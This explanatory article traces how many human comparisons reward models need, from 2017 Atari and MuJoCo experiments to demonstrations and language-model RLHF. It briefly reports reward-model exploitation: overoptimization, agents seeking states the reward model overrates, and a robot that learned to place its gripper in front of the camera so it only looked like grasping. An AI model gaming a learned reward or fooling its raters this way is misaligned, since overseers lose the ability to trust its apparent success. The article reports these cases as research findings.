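# How much human feedback it takes to train a reward model, from Atari to pretrained language models

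## How a reward model is learned from human judgments, and why the amount matters

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as a few seconds of play in a video game or a chatbot's answer to a question. Researchers fit the network to human judgments about which behaviour is better, and then train an AI system to earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, and it became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI named it as part of the training of ChatGPT. Human judgments are the expensive part, so researchers since 2017 have done a good deal of work on how many a reward model needs and how to manage with fewer.

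### Policies, rewards and pretrained models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the program reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule it uses to choose a switch setting from the temperature is called the policy. At the start the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds the training algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. In larger systems the policy is a neural network and its actions may be joystick movements or words, but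 the training loop is much the same.

A thermostat's reward takes one line of code, but nobody has such a line for a robot that scrambles an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the egg example to explain why. A designer could write a rough reward function based on the robot's sensors, but the robot would often learn behaviour that scores well on that function and still isn't what the person wanted.

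A person, rather than a formula, could reward the agent after every action, but this would take too long. Christiano and colleagues ran their Atari agents for 50 million steps at fifteen steps per second, or about 930 hours of play. Someone watching eight hours a day would need nearly four months for a single training run.

In the 2017 experiments, on Atari games and simulated robots, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted, and its training algorithm adjusted it to earn higher predicted reward. In the second, software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips and showed them to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

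Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The person only has to see that the clip in which the point is won is the better one, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which joystick movements won it. The approach relies on their explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions.

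A language model, by contrast, starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, without any human judgments. The pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on a smaller, selected set of data.

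Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations (answers written by contractors) for about 13,000 prompts. They fitted a reward model to contractors' rankings of the system's answers for 33,000 prompts. Then they trained the fine-tuned model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts, without any human labels.

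### From a comparison to a score

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. But training the policy requires a number for each behaviour, and a comparison only shows which of two is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these numbers to the comparisons.

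Let a be the score of the first option and b the score of the second. For a clip, the score is the sum of the rewards that the network predicts at each step; for a chatbot's answer it is usually one number for the whole text. The probability that a person prefers the first option is then

P = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Chess ratings work similarly. The gap between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

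To fit the network, researchers write the person's answer as a number μ, which is 1 if the person chose the first option, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for that comparison is

loss = −[μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)].

The loss on a comparison is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the person's judgment. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all comparisons.

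Suppose two clips have summed scores of 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and P = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. The model expects the person to choose the first clip about three times in four. What happens next depends on the answer:

| The person's answer | μ | Loss | Slope of the loss as the gap a − b grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| Second clip is better | 0 | 1.31 | +0.73 |
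| Equally good | ½ | 0.81 | +0.23 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores is P − μ, and training moves the gap in the direction that lowers the loss. If the person picks the first clip, the two scores move slightly further apart. If they pick the second, the scores move toward each other, and the slope is nearly three times as steep. Some comparisons therefore add much more than others, because an answer the model already predicted changes it less than a surprising one. With scores of 6 and 1, the predicted answer would change almost nothing, since P is already 0.993.

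The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, and comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, however many are collected. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them. The formula also leaves almost no room for human error when the gap is wide, although a rater may hit the wrong key as readily on an easy pair as on a hard one. To allow for this, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. That changes P to 0.9P + 0.05, so 0.73 becomes 0.71 and no prediction can exceed 0.95. One careless click then adds at most about 3 to the loss, whereas the original formula sets no limit.

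For language models, the score is typically a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the pretrained network computes from the prompt and the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that if the features stay fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. A mid-sized model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, and in practice engineers also adjust the layers underneath, which adds billions of weights. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so a few thousand comparisons cannot by themselves determine a function with that many weights. Most of what the reward model gets right must come from the network's structure and what it learned earlier.

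### Comparisons, hours and money

Researchers measure the amount of feedback in comparisons, human hours or money, and a method that needs little by one measure can need a lot by another. Contractors in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour instead of short clips. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but used less than ten times as much human time. They also found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. An experimenter can therefore reduce the number of comparisons by using longer clips without reducing the human time needed.

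Collecting judgments on text can take many hours. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individual people judge chatbot replies, 21 evaluators needed just under a minute per judgment on average. At that pace, 5,000 comparisons take about 79 hours. Asking the evaluators to explain their reasoning aloud afterwards added around five minutes per item. Rankings make comparisons harder to count, because a labeller who ranks four answers produces six pairwise comparisons that are hardly independent of one another.

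Prices vary even more than times. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of openly released reward models, puts the cost of one human preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, an estimate of the labour cost of a similar collection, calculated by dividing an earlier project's bill for crowdworkers by the number of samples it produced. A pair that language models write and judge costs one or two cents in the same paper. Banerjee and colleagues object to comparing human and synthetic data at equal numbers of samples. The objection seems right for anyone with a fixed budget, because $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for the same kind of task.

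Commercial buyers pay for much more than annotators' clicks. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones. He expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality.

The three counts differ most when the judges are specialists. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons of legal documents from practising lawyers, along with 1,539 scores against written criteria, and valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500. That is about $16 per judgment, compared with less than a cent for an Atari clip. The figure depends on how they valued the time, since much of the work was unpaid. They priced an hour at $1,000 for lawyers at partner firms and $125 for those who came through a data company.

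### The question as Leike and colleagues posed it in 2018

The cost of human feedback was hardly an obstacle for Atari games. One training run took a day of computing, which cost about $25, close to the $36 for the human labels. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns. The following year, Leike and colleagues, who were mostly at DeepMind and included several of the same people, still listed the amount of feedback first among five challenges. They were considering harder tasks, up to software engineering and running a business.

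In principle, a reward model can learn the correct reward if it has unlimited data of the right kind and a large enough network. In the extreme case, a lookup table would be enough. The practical question is whether the model can become accurate enough on the amount of data that people can produce or label within a realistic budget. That depends on how well it generalizes to behaviour that nobody has judged. A model that generalizes better needs fewer human comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

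A reward model has to be accurate on more than the examples people labelled, because training pushes the policy beyond them toward whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the reward model overrates by mistake. A small error that would hardly matter in a test on ordinary clips can come to dominate what the agent does. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Developers of language models usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, which limits the damage but does not correct the reward model's errors.

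Leike and colleagues conjecture that agents that have learned to be effective at a broad range of real-world tasks may be easier to align, if being effective requires concepts closely related to what people intend. Their examples include cooperation, fairness and theory of mind, the grasp of what others believe and want. A person would then only have to convey what they want in terms of concepts the agent already has, which could take far less effort than teaching those concepts from scratch. In the logistic regression above, a handful of comparisons may be enough to give a positive weight to a feature that already tracks whether an answer is honest, but if the network has no such feature, it first has to learn one from the comparisons.

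They present this as speculation. It holds only if competence at broad tasks depends on the relevant concepts and those concepts are close to the human ones. They question the second condition themselves, because every learner has inductive biases, tendencies that determine which of the many rules consistent with its data it learns. An agent without the human biases may solve a task in a surprising or unwanted way. As evidence they cite adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a badly wrong answer. Two reward models might agree with a person on every comparison collected but give different rewards to behaviour outside the sample, and more comparisons of the same sort would not reveal which was right. They infer that even many labels may not be enough without the right inductive bias.

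The conjecture and the counterpoint both imply that the number of comparisons needed depends heavily on what the network has learned before it is trained on any of them.

Several of the remedies they propose follow from that. One is to use data that already exists, either through pretraining or by paying people to annotate it; they estimate that annotating every film over forty minutes long on the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million. Another is to design networks whose inductive biases suit the task. Others aim to get more from the people involved:

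- collecting feedback online, while the agent trains, so that judgments concern what it currently does;
- having the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, so that people judge the most informative cases;
- letting people give feedback at several levels, for instance on a novel's spelling and separately on its plot;
- translating remarks in ordinary language into training data for the reward model.

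For tasks that people cannot judge unaided, Leike and colleagues suggest recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help with the evaluation. Adversarial training, a deliberate search for inputs that fool the reward model, however, gives people more cases to review. Leike and colleagues warn that it could push the data requirements "beyond affordable limits".

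## The first budgets: simulated robots and Atari games

People had been training agents on human feedback for about a decade before 2017. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked an expert whether the agent's latest run improved on its best one so far, and a couple of dozen answers were enough to match the best methods of the time. According to Christiano and colleagues, though, this kind of work dealt with small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and it assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The answers were needed only to set the weights. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari agents no hand-coded features, so the networks had to learn useful ones from the comparisons, and the number of comparisons rose from dozens to hundreds or thousands.

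### Feedback from a person who watches throughout

In other early methods, a person watched the agent and gave feedback while it learned. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch a program play Tetris and give its moves numerical rewards. The program learned to predict these rewards and made the move it expected to be rewarded most. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs without a teacher. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) gave trainers about ten minutes to practice and fifteen to train the agent. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which came out three months after the paper by Christiano and colleagues, also reports fifteen minutes of training for the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent, and every agent ended up scoring at least as well as its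 trainer.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that the grade a person gives an action during live training depends on what they have come to expect as well as on the action. The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog by grading each of its steps on a slider from −50 to 50, but had programmed its moves in advance so that every worker eventually saw the same mediocre step. Workers who had watched the dog behave badly until then gave that step 9.8 on average, while those who had already seen it behave in just this way gave it −18.3. A program that treats these grades as a fixed reward will therefore learn the wrong thing.

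MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding with COACH, an algorithm that treats each grade as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react to what they see, so each grade arrives about six to 24 decisions late, and the algorithm has to assign it to an earlier decision.

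Comparing two recorded clips avoids most of this. The rater judges one clip against the other rather than against an expectation, and a late answer still applies to the right clips. The agent can also keep learning when no rater is present. With COACH, the agent learns only during episodes when someone is giving feedback, and Christiano and colleagues thought this infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of experience to play well.

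Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already used clip comparisons in 2012, with simulated answers instead of human ones. Two of the three conference reviewers of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues thought it added little to earlier methods, and one called its contribution "rather incremental". The paper's main advance was using clip comparisons on larger tasks.

### How the 2017 system collected its answers

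Policy training, human comparison and reward fitting ran at the same time, so the reward for a given action could change whenever new comparisons arrived. The researchers therefore trained the policy with policy-gradient methods, which tolerate a changing reward better than some alternatives.

A contractor signed up for a time slot and read a short description of the task. For Atari, the contractor also played the game for five minutes. The contractor then watched two clips, each 1.5 seconds long for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari, and answered "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The system discarded the "can't tell" answers.

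The reward models were small. The robot model had two layers of 64 units, and the Atari model was an image network that read four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Neither was pretrained, so what they learned about a task came from the comparisons. The system trained three copies of each model on different random samples of the raters' answers, averaged the copies' scores, and sent raters the pairs on which they differed most.

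Raters compared clips more often at the start of training. On the robot tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons used clips from an untrained policy that moved at random. On Atari, the first 500 comparisons did, and the reward model was trained on them for 200 passes before the policy began to learn. Otherwise the policy might have learned bad behavior from an untrained reward model and been unable to recover. After that, the rate of comparisons fell roughly in proportion to 1/(T + c), where T is the number of frames played so far and c is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. On Atari, the rate had halved after 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth after 45 million. The later comparisons helped keep the reward model accurate as the agent improved and reached situations that nobody had judged.

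Because so many comparisons were collected early, old ones could outweigh new ones. The Atari reward model therefore trained only on the latest 3,000, and a run with 5,500 eventually discarded nearly half of its comparisons.

The researchers also took care that the agent could learn the goal only from the comparisons. They covered the score on the Atari screen and hid the signal that a life had ended. In the robot simulations, an episode normally stops when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they replaced the stop with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons.

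### How much of the behaviour people saw

A full Atari run used 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips. The clips covered 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps, or 0.55%, which is the basis for the paper's "less than 1%". Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's website, as do Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) in *Learning through human feedback*, a DeepMind post about the work. In a run of 50 million steps, 0.1% would cover only 1,000 comparisons.

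Christiano and colleagues also state that a separate reward model reduces the human interaction needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. The factor depends on whether one counts hours or judgments. Watching the whole Atari run would take about 930 hours, while the raters needed about five, a factor of nearly 190. Rewarding every step would take 50 million judgments instead of 5,500, a factor of about 9,000.

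A reward model saves human feedback because, once fitted, it can score any number of further steps without a person. The longer the policy trains, the smaller the share of steps that people have to judge. TAMER's Tetris player learned in 15 minutes, so a reward model that kept working without the trainer would have saved very little feedback there.

The budgets for the individual tasks are listed below. The human times for the robot tasks and for driving alongside other cars in Enduro are calculated from the contractors' average of three to five seconds per answer.

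| Task | Human comparisons | Human time | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 each | 35 to 58 minutes each | Contractors; one of the researchers on two tasks |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | About 5 hours each | Contractors |
| Robot doing backflips | 900 | Under an hour | The researchers |
| Robot running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | The researchers |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | 65 to 108 minutes | The researchers |

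### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks came from a standard set in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In two of them the agent balances pendulums on a cart, in one it reaches for a point with an arm, and in the other five it makes a simulated body swim, hop, walk or run. As a benchmark, the researchers trained an agent on each task by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They also ran their own method with 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, a program that answers each comparison using the true reward.

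With 700 comparisons, the method came close to the benchmark on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human answers were as efficient as scripted ones on some tasks, but on others it took up to twice as many to get the same result.

These rewards are easy to learn. Each is at most a quadratic function of distances, positions and velocities, and Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler method would have been enough if these were the only tasks. They also removed a penalty for large motor forces, because a person watching a clip can't see them.

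With 1,400 scripted comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This is surprising because the scripted comparisons contain no information beyond the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward has a more helpful shape. If a movement usually comes just before a high reward, the reward model starts to reward the movement too, so the policy gets credit for progress towards the high reward. One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that differences in the scale of the rewards, or a term that encourages the policy to vary its actions, might also be responsible.

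Some informal evidence supports the first explanation. A programmer named Rahtz rebuilt the system from the paper and published the code as *learning from human preferences*. According to the accompanying notes, the reward model for Pong seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, even though the scripted teacher based its answers only on points scored. This evidence is weak because it comes from looking at a graph of predicted rewards, but it is what the explanation predicts.

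On Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run, human answers clearly beat scripted ones. The researchers had told the contractors to prioritise standing upright over speed. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. So the advantage came at least as much from that instruction as from the contractors' own judgment. This still counts in favour of the method, because the instruction took a minute to write, whereas the equivalent bonus needs tuning.

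### Seven Atari games

The method did less well against ordinary reinforcement learning on Atari. With the scripted teacher, it matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert it eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout it never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, although the agent often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

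On most games, human raters did about as well as the scripted teacher or slightly worse, and their results were often similar to those of a scripted teacher with 40% fewer comparisons. By that measure, 5,500 human answers were about as useful as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: raters may have made mistakes, contractors working on the same run may have disagreed, and contractors answered at uneven rates, which could concentrate many answers on whatever the agent was doing at the time. On one robot task, progress became irregular because a single contractor departed from the schedule.

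Qbert and Breakout fell short for different reasons. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colours. The scripted teacher eventually brought the agent near the ordinary level of performance, so comparisons can convey what the agent needs to know. With human raters, the agent never beat the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to watch. If so, longer clips or better instructions might have helped more than extra answers of the same kind. In Breakout, even the scripted teacher, which makes no mistakes, got the agent to a score of only 20, or 50 with enough comparisons, so the number of comparisons seems to have mattered there. Leike, Martic and Legg write more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" on both games.

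Enduro is a racing game in which the player must overtake other cars. A car that drives at random rarely overtakes anything, so the ordinary algorithm has little to learn from. The scripted teacher had the same difficulty because it based its answers on the same reward. People tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car. Trained on their answers, the agent outperformed the ordinary algorithm and did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm.

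A reviewer guessed that people judge how promising a situation looks as well as the points scored in the clip. Enduro fits this guess, even though the instructions told raters to consider only what they saw happen. Such judgments can help an agent that rarely reaches the reward by itself, but only if some of its clips show progress for people to prefer. The seven games did not include very hard cases such as Montezuma's Revenge, which researchers took up in 2018 with the help of demonstrations.

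All these results with human raters come from a single run per task, while the scripted curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) shows how misleading one run can be. Rahtz had settings that worked on the simplest possible task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, but when Rahtz ran them three more times, only one run succeeded. A difference between human and scripted answers on any one game could therefore easily be luck. The findings on Ant and Enduro are more credible because in both cases there is a specific reason why the human answers should have been better. The 40% figure is also more credible because it draws on several games, though it is still a rough reading of noisy curves.

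### Behaviours that had no score

The method was meant for tasks without a reward function, and the researchers tried three such tasks. With 900 comparisons, a one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg. In Enduro, the agent learned to stay almost exactly level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

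OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience in the simulator. The 900 pairs of clips add up to 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of the 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand. Its six lines multiply the robot's backward roll by a factor that depends on its height and two smaller terms. By their own account, the resulting flip was a lot less elegant than the one trained from feedback.

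The backflip is the paper's best demonstration of what the method is for, but it is also the least measured. There was no true reward to plot, so readers have to judge the result from the videos. The researchers, who knew how the system worked, gave the feedback themselves. Leike, Martic and Legg cite the backflip as something a non-expert could teach in about 30 minutes. The original paper doesn't support that claim, although contractors who didn't know the algorithm did train agents on most of the robot tasks in a similar time.

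Rahtz reproduced the Enduro behaviour with human answers, on a modified version of the game in which the weather doesn't change. The first 500 comparisons took about an hour, or about seven seconds each, which was slower than the contractors' average. More comparisons followed during the hour in which the policy trained. The reproduction didn't use the three copies of the reward model or the falling rate of questions, so neither was essential with a budget of this size.

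Rahtz also noted that a rater in Enduro ends up judging clips from nearly every position the car can take on the track, so it is unclear how much the reward model generalizes and how much it memorizes. If it mostly memorizes, 1,300 comparisons were enough because Enduro has few situations that matter, and a task with many more such situations would need many more comparisons.

OpenAI describes another failure that more answers from the raters would not have fixed. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. The raters couldn't judge depth, so they rewarded it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture.

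### Clips, scores and the timing of questions

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In these tests, a scripted teacher provided 700 comparisons on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari.

The researchers compared single frames with clips only on the robot tasks. Agents trained on single frames did much worse with the same number of comparisons, and would have needed many more to catch up. Using single frames or very short clips would also have saved little time, because a person needs a moment to understand any clip. In early experiments, cutting clips below one or two seconds hardly made the answers faster, while for longer clips the time grew in proportion to the length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this proportion held, so that raters spent little of their time working out what was happening.

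In another test, the teacher scored each clip with its true total reward, and the network learned to predict that score directly. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, even though a score carries more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards vary widely in size, which makes exact values hard to fit, while a comparison only requires the right order. On Atari, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better. Both tests used perfect scores from a program. People are less consistent when they give scores, so the case for comparisons is probably stronger with human raters than these results suggest.

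The most striking failure came from asking all the questions at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. A player that moves at random loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing the ball is bad, but it has little chance to learn that getting the ball past the opponent is good. Once the agent stopped missing, it was in situations that nobody had judged. Leike, Martic and Legg describe the same problem when feedback stopped too early. The reward model overestimated the reward in unfamiliar situations, and the agent learned to seek them out.

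The number of comparisons was about the same as in the successful runs, so a feedback budget is hard to interpret without knowing when people gave the answers. Collecting answers during training also takes scheduling work that a count of hours leaves out. The five hours of judging for an Atari game had to be spread over a training run of about a day, with contractors booked for different slots.

### Labour against computing

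Christiano and colleagues based their conclusion about diminishing returns on their estimate that each run cost $36 for labour and $25 for computing. For the computing cost, they assumed a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card at $700 a month. These figures support their conclusion for Atari. Even with free human feedback, a run would have cost $25, so improving feedback efficiency could not have cut the total by more than about 60%.

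The estimate covers one successful run and excludes the development work before it. Rahtz's reproduction took eight months of spare time and about $850 of computing, partly because Rahtz had to repeat runs. Most of that effort went into debugging the software, and little of it went into giving human feedback.

The conference version omits the remark about diminishing returns and the footnote with the costs. Leike, Martic and Legg took a different view in the month the paper first appeared. They wrote that the number of clip pairs needed per task, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems. The two views are compatible, because the $36 cost depends on contractors being able to learn to judge a task by playing for five minutes and then taking about four seconds per answer.

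## Adding demonstrations

The year after the first Atari experiments, some of the same researchers tried to use fewer comparisons by giving the agent demonstrations, which are recordings of a person playing the game, before anyone compared its clips (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*). They saw two problems with using comparisons alone: each comparison carries very little information, and an agent that starts by moving at random may never do anything worth comparing.

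### How much an hour of comparisons can carry

Ibarz and colleagues put the yield of comparisons at "a few hundred bits per hour per human". They don't show the calculation, but it is short. At four seconds per answer, a rater gives 900 answers an hour. At no more than one bit each, these carry at most 900 bits. If the rater picks the wrong clip in a fraction e of cases, the ceiling for each answer falls to

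1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.

If 5% of answers are wrong, each answer provides 0.71 bits, or about 640 bits an hour at 900 comparisons an hour. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates between 5% and 10% and used a rate of 750 comparisons an hour, which gives 400 to 540 bits an hour.

Even this assumes that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already gives one clip a 90% chance of being better, an answer with a 5% error rate carries only about 0.3 bits. Ties can be just as uninformative, because in a game with rare rewards, most pairs of clips contain no reward and the rater keeps calling them ties.

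A demonstrator, by contrast, chooses one of 18 joystick actions fifteen times a second, which provides at most about 225,000 bits an hour. The actual rate must be far lower, because a player's next action is usually easy to guess from the last one. Still, the gap is wide enough to explain why an hour of play might be more useful than an hour of labeling.

Demonstrations and comparisons also provide different information. A demonstration shows that one course of action is better than the alternatives from the same starting point, while a comparison can be between any two courses of action, wherever they begin. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows formally that comparisons across all possible pairs leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations of the best behaviour. But nobody has time to compare all possible pairs, so the result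 doesn't settle which kind of feedback to collect on a small budget.

### Imitating first, comparing afterwards

The training procedure had six steps:

1. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game, which took between 12 and 84 minutes in total.
2. The policy learned to imitate this play. Its network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, and training pushed the estimate for the tester's action above all the others by a fixed margin.
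3. The imitating policy played the game, and the rater compared 500 pairs of clips from its play.
4. The researchers fitted the reward model to these answers.
5. The policy trained on the demonstrations again, this time with the reward model's scores for each recorded step.
6. The main training followed, in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. In each round the policy trained on the predicted rewards, the rater compared new pairs, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far.

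The demonstrations stayed in the agent's memory throughout, so it kept learning to imitate them. The researchers picked the pairs at random. They had tried choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed, as in 2017, but this slowed training and didn't improve the results.

Some runs also used the demonstrations to produce comparisons without a rater. The software paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the better one. Each human comparison involves two clips, so the first 500 produced 1,000 automatic comparisons, which would have taken a person about 80 minutes. These automatic labels are reliable only to the extent that the demonstrator plays better than the early agent at any given moment.

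### Results on nine games

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it finds any reward. The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, and they also tested schedules with a half, a quarter and a sixth of that. A scripted teacher made the comparisons in most runs, while human contractors made them in a smaller set that used demonstrations but no automatic labels.

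The scores below come from runs with the scripted teacher and the full budget. The last column shows results for the same kind of agent trained on demonstrations and the actual game score.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
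| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most clearly in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent made no progress there from comparisons alone, because it never reached anything that a teacher could prefer. In Hero, extra comparisons didn't help until the agent had demonstrations. In Qbert, the agent did better with demonstrations and the smallest schedule of comparisons than with the full schedule and no demonstrations. At the researchers' rate of 750 answers an hour, the smallest schedule takes about three hours of human time, including time spent playing the demonstrations,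 and the full schedule takes about nine.

Adding comparisons also helped imitation a good deal. Ibarz and colleagues report that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, however, comparisons made the imitating agent worse unless the automatic labels were included.

They conclude that, across all games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Four games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert) gained a great deal, but in most of the others the demonstrations made no significant difference. The estimate also counts an hour of an expert tester's time as equal to an hour of a contractor's. However, a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough to provide much of the benefit.

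Demonstrations hurt the agent's performance in games where the demonstrator played badly. In Enduro, the demonstrator averaged 641 points, and the agent reached 1,600 without the demonstrations but only 1,200 with them. In Breakout, good players send the ball through a gap so that it bounces around behind the wall. The demonstrator never did this, so the automatic labels trained the reward model to prefer worse play.

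The table also shows that the feedback needed depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task, so amounts from different papers are hard to compare directly. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the 2017 policy-gradient algorithm with DQN, and in some games this changed the results as much as the demonstrations did. With 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, the older algorithm had scored 13,000 on Qbert and 10,000 on BeamRider, but nothing on Enduro. The large gain on Qbert therefore only brought the new agent to about the older algorithm's score.

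Even with demonstrations, the agent never learned to surface in Seaquest, where the player earns points by shooting enemies and more points by bringing divers to the surface. One reason is that it is hard to learn from comparisons how much more a rescue is worth. Comparing 10 points with 11 has the same result as comparing 10 with 100, so the reward model can learn the size of the difference only from a chain of comparisons with intermediate rewards. The other reason is that the researchers had replaced the end of the game with a penalty that was too small to matter.

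### Why human raters did worse

The contractors' answers led to better play than the scripted teacher's only in BeamRider. The results were similar in most games, but the contractors' answers led to clearly worse play in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Labeling mistakes account for part of this. When the researchers had the scripted teacher make errors at various rates, error rates of 5% to 10% hardly mattered in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Informative pairs are rare in that game, so the reward model has few correct answers to outweigh a wrong one.

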